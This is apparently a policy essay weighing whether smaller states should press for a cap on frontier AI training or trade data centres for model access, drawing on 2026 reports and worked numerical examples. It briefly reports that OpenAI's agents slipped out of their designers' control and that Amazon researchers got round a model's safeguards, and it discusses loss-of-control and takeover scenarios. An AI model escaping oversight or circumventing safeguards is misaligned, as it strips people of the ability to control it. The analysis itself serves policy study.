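According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Jacob Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic in September that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei, who ran Anthropic, thinks the risk can be very small. Salvaggio regards both the intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement as speculative. Together, these views don't give a foreign minister a usable estimate of the risk.

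The inequality makes the problem a little easier, because the government only needs to know whether a cap would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than its own break-even point. For the non-frontier state in the table, that point is a fall of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose its advisers see a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists are right and a cap would lower the probability by ten points, and otherwise expect the cap to make no difference. The expected fall is one point, so the state should sign. If they see only a one-in-fifty chance, the expected fall is 0.2 points and it should refuse.

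Both weights are defensible on present evidence. The calculation also allows the view of the most alarmed people to decide the answer, even when nearly everyone else rejects it. A government that dislikes this could sign a cap that expires unless the parties renew it, and demand better evidence before each renewal.

### Poor countries may want the benefits sooner

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) lists cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and much faster economic growth among the benefits. A poor country with high mortality has more to gain from early cures than its share of world income in the table implies. An extra dollar also matters more there. If the government in the example valued each dollar of early growth as much as two dollars of avoided loss, its $60 billion of early growth would count as $120 billion, and it would be indifferent to the cap.

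The comparison looks different when measured in lives. If new treatments would save 10,000 lives a year in a country of 50 million people, a cap that delays them by three years would lead to 30,000 more deaths. If the cap also lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, its net effect depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill everyone in the country, the cap would save 500,000 lives on average. If it would kill one million people, the cap would save only 10,000, and the country would be better off without it. The lives saved equal the lives lost when the catastrophe would kill three million people, or 6% of the population.

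So this objection is strong against a cap meant to prevent serious but limited accidents, and much weaker if the danger is extinction. It also depends on poor countries getting the new treatments promptly. New medicines often reach them late, and a training cap would leave clinics free to use existing models, so delay may do less harm than in the example. Some health ministers will still prefer saving lives they are sure they can save now to saving lives they might save later, and one can't show by arithmetic that they are wrong.

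### A line that inspectors could test

A government that accepts the argument so far still can't write "no AI that might escape control" into a treaty, because loss of control is an outcome that people would observe for certain only when it was too late. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that AI has no common measure of when a model becomes dangerous, unlike nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories. It proposes that federal agencies write such a scale, including levels for loss of control, within six months. A treaty would need a similar scale that Chinese inspectors would also accept.

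Recursive self-improvement is a popular substitute because laboratories carry it out and leave records of it. An inspector could check who proposed an experiment, who approved it and which model ran it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Outsiders could check this by comparing the date the model was ready with the date it first worked on a successor. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

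Automated AI research has a fairly direct link to loss of control. The AI Security Institute's primer warns that it could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and test safeguards. The more of the research AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next, so a flaw in one model could pass to its successors before anyone noticed. Campaigners also want to limit this capability. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) calls for immediate limits on self-improvement.

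A cap on recursive self-improvement would be hard to define. The AI Security Institute uses the term for full automation, with no human intervention. A treaty that banned only that would be easy to evade, because a laboratory could keep one employee to approve whatever the models proposed. A stricter treaty would need a numerical limit on how much of the research AI could lead. If that limit had been 10% of a laboratory's research, Anthropic would have exceeded it within months by its own count, and another company could count differently. A much lower limit might cover ordinary coding assistants, which small developers in non-frontier states also use. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine development from recursive self-improvement, and negotiators would have to answer that before they could agree on a cap.

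A rule on self-improvement is also an imperfect substitute for a rule on loss of control, because it could restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Scribner (2026) points out in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that crossing the threshold is not dangerous in itself. And a model that people designed can still slip out of their control, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A strict rule could also slow safety work, because OpenAI's chief scientist hopes AI will help develop safeguards for later models. A rule on self-improvement is still more practical than one on loss of control, since inspectors could find a breach before an accident.

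### What a compute ceiling would miss

Counting chips is easier than reading a laboratory's research logs, so most proposed treaties would use a compute ceiling to limit self-improvement. The METR study suggests that a ceiling would only partly work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A ceiling on the size of training runs would have removed the usual gains from larger runs, but probably not most of the acceleration.

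Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI systems that could handle the whole development cycle, from framing a question to testing the new model. Some analysts expect such systems to set off a runaway loop. Sceptics reply that a shortage of computing power would hold these systems back, since even a brilliant researcher needs chips to run experiments. If the sceptics are right, limiting a laboratory's total compute would restrain the loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

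In Tadepalli's formula, research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute has an exponent of 0.45. Suppose AI multiplies a laboratory's research labour by ten while a treaty freezes its research compute. Progress would still speed up about 3.5 times, because 10^0.55 is about 3.5. To restore the old pace, the treaty would have to cut research compute by about 94%. A smaller cut would be enough if compute matters more than the formula assumes. But a ceiling on single training runs wouldn't cut research compute at all.

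The one-point fall in the table could come from a cap that removes a fifth of a 5% risk. If laboratories can automate their research beneath the ceiling, the cap may remove only a twentieth of the risk, or a quarter of a point. A non-frontier state would then get $30 billion worth of protection in exchange for up to $60 billion in delayed benefits. Such a cap might also delay fewer benefits, but perhaps not many fewer if laboratories kept improving models internally without releasing them. The state should therefore insist on limits on research compute and on inspectors who can see how laboratories use AI in their research. The risk of losing control of AI gives it little reason to sign an agreement that caps only training runs.

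## The case for capping superintelligence even if it could be controlled

If researchers could make a superintelligence do exactly what its owner wanted, the United States and China would have less reason to accept a cap. Countries like Chile and Vietnam would still have a reason, because the owner could use the system to overrule them.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a change from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, anarchy means only that no authority stands above states, and it gives small countries some protection. A country that quarrels with a great power can seek help from that power's rivals, and the great power has to consider what it would lose by using force to get its way. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no serious rival and might lose very little by using force.

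### From a research lead to dominance

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines how this could happen if no international agreement prevents it, focusing on scenarios in which AI progresses quickly.

The process starts when a superpower automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. From then on, a country's strength in every strategic field depends on how good its best AI is at AI research. The country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead grows. In a hypothetical case where the leader's systems become twice as capable each year and the follower's become 1.5 times as capable, a leader that starts 10% ahead has systems more than four times as capable as the follower's after five years.

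The leader can then turn its research lead into military power, until it has a decisive strategic advantage over every other state, including the other superpower. Both superpowers can foresee this, so both race. If the trailing superpower realises it is going to lose, it has a last chance to attack the leader's AI programme. The race ends with one superpower permanently dominant, with people losing control of AI, or with a war between major powers.

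Middle powers can do little to change this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by withholding chips and the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to specify which step in a research programme would trigger a strike, and it couldn't carry out the threat gradually.

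Other writers start from a similar premise and conclude that their side must win. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States must develop it first. In the more measured *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects AI to become powerful enough to shift the balance of power among nations and wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

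### Vassal's Wager

A middle power that can neither compete in the AI race nor stop it may ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if the superpowers avoid a devastating war and the middle power's patron is the first to develop overwhelmingly powerful AI and keeps control of it. The patron must then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nobody could force it to.

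The probabilities in this table are invented. Each one assumes that the conditions in the rows above it have already held.

| Condition | Probability | All conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers avoid a devastating war | 80% | 80% |
| The patron wins the race | 60% | 48% |
| The patron keeps control of its AI | 90% | 43% |
| The patron respects its ally's sovereignty | 70% | 30% |

The wager has about a 30% chance of succeeding, even though no single condition looks unlikely. Each condition would need a probability of about 84% to raise the overall chance to 50%.

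The 70% figure may be too high, because the patron's dominance would be permanent and its restraint would have to be permanent too. If each four-year term brought a 2% chance that a new government would break the promise, the promise would have only a 60% chance of lasting a century. On the other hand, the table assumes that a state that backs the loser always loses its independence. If the winner spared such a state a quarter of the time, the total would rise to about 37%.

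A state can make the wager and also ask for a cap, perhaps through the kind of coalition treaty that the same researchers have since proposed. If asking has a one-in-five chance of producing a cap that works, and the state is otherwise left with the wager, its chance of staying independent rises from 30% to 44%. Asking might annoy the patron, but even if that lowered the last probability in the table from 70% to 50%, the state's overall chance would be 37%, still better than with the wager alone. In that case, asking would be a mistake only if the chance of getting a working cap were below about 11%.

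### A prize for two states and a loss for the rest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when a superpower would want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. It finds that a moratorium becomes possible when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of geopolitical supremacy. A non-frontier state has no prospect of supremacy, so it has no such benefit to weigh against the harm.

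A simple scoring, again with invented numbers, shows the difference. The present balance of power scores 0. Winning the race scores 100 for a superpower, living under another state's dominance scores −50 for any state, and loss of control scores −200 for any state. In this example, the two superpowers are equally likely to win.

If there is no risk of losing control, each superpower gains 25 points on average, so each prefers to race. A non-frontier state loses 50 points whoever wins, so it prefers a ban even with no such risk. The superpowers prefer a ban only if the chance of losing control is above about 11%.

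Better safety research would therefore make the race more attractive to Washington and Beijing, while other governments would still have most of their reasons to oppose it. The superpowers might accept caps on misuse or runaway AI for their own sake, but a cap on controllable superintelligence would deny each an advantage it hopes to gain. Of the three caps, this one fits the interests of non-frontier states most closely, and it is probably the hardest to get the superpowers to accept.

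The argument depends heavily on the 50-point loss. A Forethought newsletter post on how middle powers could avoid being left behind considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output. People elsewhere could still be very rich by today's standards and live without American interference. A government with a poor population might prefer that to the present if it believed the gains would spread abroad. If it valued the extra wealth at more than 50 points, it would want the race to go ahead, even though it would be giving up its independence for an income the winner could later withdraw.

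Arguing for a cap by warning that the winner of the race will rule the world could also backfire, because it gives Washington and Beijing a reason to hurry. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that states may race all-out because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks.)

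### Would the lead keep growing?

Past technologies have mostly spread, and their inventors' leads have shrunk. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies 4,000 times to see when AI would break this pattern. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in technology, AI adoption and computing hardware.

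In about 20% of the runs, the system was stable and the gap between the leader and the follower tended to close. In 39% to 62% of the runs, depending on the leader's head start and how fast capital moved, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. An intelligence explosion, in which a lead in technology feeds its own growth, was present in 96% of these cases.

Sytsma drew the number that governs the technology gap evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero counts as an intelligence explosion. About five-eighths of the runs therefore had one built in, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Comparing the runs with and without an intelligence explosion is more informative. Nearly 80% of those with one reached the hundredfold gap, against about 5% of those without. Most of the case for expecting permanent dominance therefore depends on AI research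 speeding itself up.

Being richer than another country is also different from being able to give it orders, as Sytsma points out. The American economy is already more than 100 times the size of Kenya's, yet Kenya governs itself. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate by building AGI. The country that built it would still have to use it for specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which sometimes wouldn't work. The paper considers how AGI could affect economic growth, control of information, military strength and domestic politics, along with the risk of losing control of it, and finds limits in each case. It covers AI at roughly human level, so its conclusions may not hold for superintelligence.

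Some researchers also doubt the military case. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of getting AGI first are uncertain and easy to overstate, because armies already adapt in ways that would deny even a perfect intelligence easy victories. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal, because operators can keep command systems off every network and an attack on the missiles might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

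These are good reasons to doubt that the United States could soon dictate to China. They are less reassuring for Indonesia, which has no nuclear weapons. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state get its way against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so at negligible cost. Great powers can already defeat most small states, and they hold back in large part because of the cost. Superintelligence could remove that restraint long before it could enable the United States to defeat China.

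A tie between the superpowers would not solve the problem either. Delaney thinks China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Other countries would then face two far stronger powers instead of one, though they could at least play them off against each other. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that even if AI stops improving well short of superintelligence, middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage once foreign companies have automated much of their economies.

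### Copying, theft and sabotage

The model also assumes that laggards can't close the gap, though so far they have. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes how open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months, but adds that this may not last. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which suggests that CNAS thinks a laggard could catch up.

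CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* is more pessimistic, arguing that middle powers will never catch up once advanced AI is building its successors. Both claims may be right, since they concern different periods. The gap between open models and the best released ones also understates the leaders' advantage, because it leaves out models companies still use only internally.

Stealing AI models might preserve a balance between the superpowers, but it would help smaller states less. Delaney notes that China might fall behind even with the same models as the United States, because it has fewer chips. A country with 1% of the leader's chips could run only about 1% as many copies of a stolen model, and its researchers would get correspondingly less help.

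A laggard could also slow the leader by force. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, starting with cyberattacks on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, using China as the laggard, and gives each a personal probability:

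- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone: 70%.
- If so, China's attacks delay American development by at least six months: 60%.
- If so, the United States backs down: 60%.

Multiplying these gives about 25%. Other countries would then get a slowdown without negotiating a treaty or paying for one. But the same figures give a 17% chance that China attacks and Washington doesn't back down, which could lead to the war in which Vassal's Wager fails. States that host American data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, might also become targets.

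### Would the winner spare its allies?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* claims that an ally would have no recourse if the winner turned on it, but not that the ally would fare as badly as a rival. Allies have reasons to expect better treatment. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI, and Chatham House describes it as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Delaney argues that a dominant United States might leave even China alone, because a confrontation would divert American resources from growth and sacrifice gains from trade.

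The Emirati example shows how Washington treats a partner it still needs. The UAE bargained with its capital, energy and location, and a superpower whose AI had made it vastly richer might not need any of these. Still, an ally probably has better prospects than a rival. If the chance of respectful treatment in the table were 90% instead of 70%, the wager would succeed 39% of the time. Most of the danger comes from the other conditions, which an ally can do little to influence.

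Forethought proposes making the promise binding by building a superintelligence that refuses to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. It acknowledges that the United States would have to be unable to break the promise even by retraining the AI, replacing it or bombing its data centres, which means permanently handing military and political power to the AI. Allies couldn't verify this by inspecting the training run alone, because they would have to judge whether people with other AI systems could overpower the one that had made the promise. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

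Delaney discusses a similar safeguard for China and doubts that Washington would accept such tight constraints. An ally that relies on the wager should therefore not assume that American goodwill will last, even if the present government is sincere.

### Where to draw the line

A treaty against superintelligence would need to define the word, which has recently become harder to use. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" in that sense would therefore also ban ordinary AI tools such as spam filters.

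The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the statutory one. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Whatever the motive, an American official can now talk about promoting super intelligence and mean ordinary software. Negotiators would therefore do better to describe the forbidden abilities in the treaty itself.

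Researchers don't agree on those abilities either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Delaney's definition refers to strategically important domains instead, so a system that could run every business but not plan a war might meet the first definition but not Delaney's. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* focuses on AI advanced enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. This is closest to what non-frontier states fear, but inspectors couldn't test for it by examining a model, because the advantage also depends on what everyone else has.

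A training cap limits how capable the best models are, but dominance depends on the gap between countries. The cap would narrow that gap only if the followers kept improving while the leaders waited. Because the cap applies to everyone, the followers could reach it but not pass it.

The danger may also develop without a clear warning. CNAS says AGI could emerge gradually or out of sight, which would blur the line between the periods before and after it. Delaney points out that a leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

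Waiting for proof would make restrictions less likely to work. Sytsma tested a case where the follower acts only after the leader has become five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raised the success rate in cases with an intelligence explosion to about 25%.

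A cap meant to prevent dominance would therefore have to apply before AI research becomes largely automated. If it were set far above today's models, a laboratory could build a lead that no later treaty could undo. A cap meant to prevent loss of control would apply at about the same point and require the same limits on research compute.

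## The case for seeking access to frontier AI instead of a cap

A government can agree that a cap would be good for its people and still decide not to ask for one. Most countries have little influence in Washington or Beijing, so a request for a cap may achieve nothing. They could use that influence to secure access to the best American models instead.

### Why asking for a cap may be a waste of influence

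Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a country's rules cannot constrain frontier developers based elsewhere. His main example is the EU's AI Act, which Brussels has repeatedly delayed enforcing. He expects that a developer that found a rule too burdensome would get the American government to help it escape. He thinks this kind of regulation works best the first time, while few politicians are paying attention, as with the EU's privacy law. AI is now too prominent for that, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would invite Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

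Leicht thinks treaties are even less promising, because the United Nations has no real power over an issue that a major power wants left alone. He also thinks pursuing them does harm. It lets Americans who oppose safety rules dismiss those rules as European imports, and it makes governments elsewhere distrust campaigners who want them to use scarce national leverage on a global cause. He would rather see that effort go into preparing economies for AI and into defences against misuse, which countries that can't regulate the models have little choice but to fund.

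Leicht takes the danger seriously. In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) described what a slowdown would require. In Leicht's view, the industry would have to agree on a standard and a way to check compliance, and the American government would have to support it. President Trump had shown no interest, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". The Canadian and Indonesian governments control none of these conditions. Singer thinks China may change its position once its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models, but that would not depend on other countries' lobbying either.

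Lobbying for a cap also has a free-rider problem, because a cap protects every country, including those that did nothing to bring it about, while an access agreement benefits only the country that negotiates it. In the earlier example, a cap was worth a net $60 billion to the non-frontier state. Suppose that state's lobbying would raise the chance of a cap by one percentage point, for an expected gain of $0.6 billion, while the same effort would raise the chance of a $20 billion access deal by ten points, for an expected gain of $2 billion. The state should then seek access, even though the cap is worth three times as much.

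If twenty such states lobbied together and raised the chance of a cap by twenty percentage points, each would gain $12 billion. But any one of them could do better by leaving, since it would lose $0.6 billion and gain $2 billion. Leicht makes a similar objection to a coalition plan from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, saying that members would gain a lot by defecting.

### The permanent periphery

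Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the real danger for countries without frontier AI is bearing its risks while missing most of its benefits. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that AI eventually transforms the economy and the balance of power.

A country without frontier models would face the risks of AI whatever it did. Criminals can attack it with models that run elsewhere, and foreign companies with better AI can undercut its exporters. To get the benefits, it would have to buy access from American companies, which have reasons to limit it. Customers may misuse a model or copy it by training on its outputs, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. Unlike Portuguese workers, American workers who lose their jobs can at least vote for a government that is able to tax the AI companies.

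People on the periphery would still get richer by today's standards, but they would fall behind. If two countries start with equal incomes and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 5%, the faster one is 1.8 times as rich after twenty years. If it grows by 12% instead, it is 6.5 times as rich.

This matters less if cheap models stay close to the best ones. Leicht acknowledges that it is uncertain whether they will, but expects the frontier to matter, partly because companies behind the leaders are losing ground in computing power. In some contests, such as cyber defence and financial trading, no fixed level of ability is good enough, because a defender or trader has to match the opponent's AI.

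Leicht mainly warns against trying to become self-sufficient. A government that keeps out American AI to protect its own developers leaves its other companies with worse tools, and soon has to protect them too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and then re-entered world markets, but they were growing faster than their competitors. He does not expect Europe's ageing economies to grow faster than theirs, especially if AI speeds up growth elsewhere.

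### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered a public release unsafe. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix the flaws first. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries would join once they met its security requirements. Some were in India, Japan, France and Canada, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*.

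A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but only a few trusted Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer.

On 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

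The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

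On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Baran (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

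Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access only in September, according to Techzine, though months of negotiation over the terms caused part of the delay.

The episode shows that the American government can cut off foreign users of a model at once and without explaining why. Nine days before the order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

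The cut-off is weaker evidence that Washington will favour American companies over allied ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, given while Fable was still unavailable, Leicht called it a "red herring" because American customers had lost the model too. He is right about the effect on the market, but the order applied only to foreigners, and Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check nationality. American organisations also got Mythos 5 first when it came back.

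The episode also does not show what a long cut-off would do, because customers lost one new model for less than three weeks and could still use older ones. Washington's stated reason was security, so this was not a case of punishing allies over an unrelated dispute. That may not be the full explanation, since the interviewer mentioned a WIRED report that the order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China.

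### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht proposes that countries host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. The developers are short of computing power for serving customers. He thinks a country that could provide about a gigawatt within one to two years could ask developers to offer its market every model they sell in the United States.

He would make these deals with the companies rather than with Washington, which can reopen a bargain over an unrelated issue. Last December, American negotiators brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A company that depends on foreign data centres would have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the host country. However, no existing agreement contains such a guarantee. Access to restricted models like Mythos would also require the host's companies to meet American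 security standards, including on their ties to China.

Competition economist Caffarra (2026) attacks the economics of this plan in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She expects that American companies would take most of the profits if European factories ran on American models and computing power, and she wants Europe to build its own computing power and software. Leicht estimates that the most ambitious version of independence, a joint frontier model built by several middle powers, would cost about $500 billion over four years. He doubts any government would pay for it, but admits that every other strategy is a bet that the frontier will matter less than he fears or that America will stay reliable.

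### Ways to reduce dependence

States have options between full dependence and a $500 billion project. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning more national control over how a country develops and uses AI. The last column of the table is an inference, since the paper does not discuss training caps.

| Strategy | Example | Main weakness | Likely effect of a training cap |
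|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan | Technology or markets may shift | Chip sales may fall, but inspectors need the country's help |
| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | The superpower's priorities may change | The superpower has fewer new models to share |
| Share costs and rules with other countries | European Union | Members must trust each other and keep to the plan | Joint training runs may reach the ceiling |
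| Hedge by mixing suppliers | Japan | Costly and technically difficult | Cheaper models catch up, so switching becomes easier |

Specialising gives a country the most bargaining power, but few countries have a company like ASML, and those that do can lose it. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain. Alignment is the quickest way to get strong models, but it leaves a country most exposed to a repeat of what happened in June. Hedging would have limited the damage then, since a ministry already using several suppliers could have switched between them. For a poor country without a strong bloc around it, a modest hedge built on open-weight models may be the only affordable choice.

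Sharing may also cause conflict with the United States. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, that would bar members from also joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. Reuters, which obtained the draft, could not establish whether officials would send it. If they did, the rule could apply to a group of countries building joint AI capacity, and perhaps also to one campaigning for a cap.

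### Forethought's plan

Forethought proposes a plan for middle powers to stay independent even if an American company builds superintelligence. Middle powers would start by keeping as much economic and military leverage as possible. They would support the United States against China and insist on access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. To make a cut-off harmful to the United States, they could host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies and keep China available as another supplier. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access.

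They would then use this leverage to get the safeguard discussed earlier, a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. That promise would be hard to make binding. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough, but advises middle powers to press for the second stage from the start, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

In the first stage, access alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also take only a small part of the gains, as makers of general-purpose technologies often have, most of the surplus from AI would arise abroad.

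Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output, its developers are all American and keep 20% of that gain, and three-quarters of the remaining $8 trillion goes to other countries. Those countries receive $6 trillion, or 60% of the gain. If the developers keep 60%, other countries receive $3 trillion. With the same three-quarters split, more than half the gain goes abroad only if developers keep less than a third.

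The three-quarters share could also fall. If AI-run factories in the United States can replace German and Japanese ones, Germany and Japan lose what made them useful. Their share of the surplus may therefore be large for some years and then shrink.

Forethought would want middle powers to demand a pause if the United States were heading for total dominance. But it thinks Washington might refuse if the risk of losing control of AI looked low, and it regards a pause as only a stopgap.

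### Would a cap help in each of Carnegie's scenarios?

The value of access depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes four scenarios that differ in how fast the frontier advances and in the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. One scenario, Chokepoint World, combines fast progress with a large gap.

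| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |

Carnegie's subject is national strategy, so the following judgements about caps are inferences.

In Chokepoint World, a cap would probably help a middle power. One or a few companies have systems that nobody can easily copy, and the American government has the means and motive to restrict them. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a position in the supply chain that Washington can't do without, but most countries have no such position. A cap would slow the leader and give others time to catch up, provided it also covered the research that widens the gap. But a cap would also be hardest to get in this world, because the leader would have the most to lose.

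In Transform or Die, powerful models spread quickly and cheaply, to criminals as well as hospitals. A cap would help a country that needs more time to retrain workers and strengthen its defences, but it would hurt one that adapts quickly, because a cap low enough to have an effect would also hold back the open models that country uses.

Under Tiered Access, a cap would probably do a middle power little good and could hurt it. The country can't get the best models, and a cap on training wouldn't oblige anyone to share them. Governments enforcing the cap might also treat wider access as a danger. A fixed cap would let cheaper models catch up eventually, but the country would gain more by negotiating a place in a higher tier.

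A cap would most likely hurt states without frontier models in the Adopt for Advantage scenario, where good models are cheap and change slowly, so countries gain by using them well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers could even lead the world in this. A cap set well above existing models would do little harm, but one that restricted training would delay improvements while reducing a smaller danger.

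These judgements expose a tension in Leicht's position. His periphery argument assumes fast progress and a lasting gap. Those are the conditions of Chokepoint World, where a cap would help most. A cap that slowed the frontier would also make it easier for countries that had fallen behind to catch up. His case against asking for a cap therefore depends mainly on his belief that nobody can get one.

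### What access cannot do

Supporters of a cap can reply that access does not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. A country with guaranteed access to the best models would suffer as much as any other if an AI escaped from a laboratory in California.

Deals that exchange data centres for access might even increase that risk. If foreign data centres serve more of a developer's customers, the developer can use more of its own chips for research. In Tadepalli's formula, 20% more research compute speeds up progress by about 9% if research labour stays the same. One host country would add much less than that, but many countries following the same advice could together add that much.

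The supplier's government can also withdraw access, whatever the company has promised. Leicht expects the companies to lobby for their customers, and what happened in June partly supports this, since Fable was back in under three weeks. But he says that guaranteed commercial access is insurance against falling behind economically and was never meant for a security emergency. Supporters of a cap are worried about that kind of emergency. A superpower can end access in an afternoon. It could abandon a cap too, but training a model above the ceiling would take it weeks or months, during which inspectors might notice.

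A country could ask for both access and a cap, because a training cap would leave data centres free to run existing models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that middle powers cannot enforce a pause but can convene talks and draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. Drafting standards uses much less influence than threatening to withhold chips, so it may be worthwhile even if it raises the chance of a cap only slightly.

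### Where the two camps disagree

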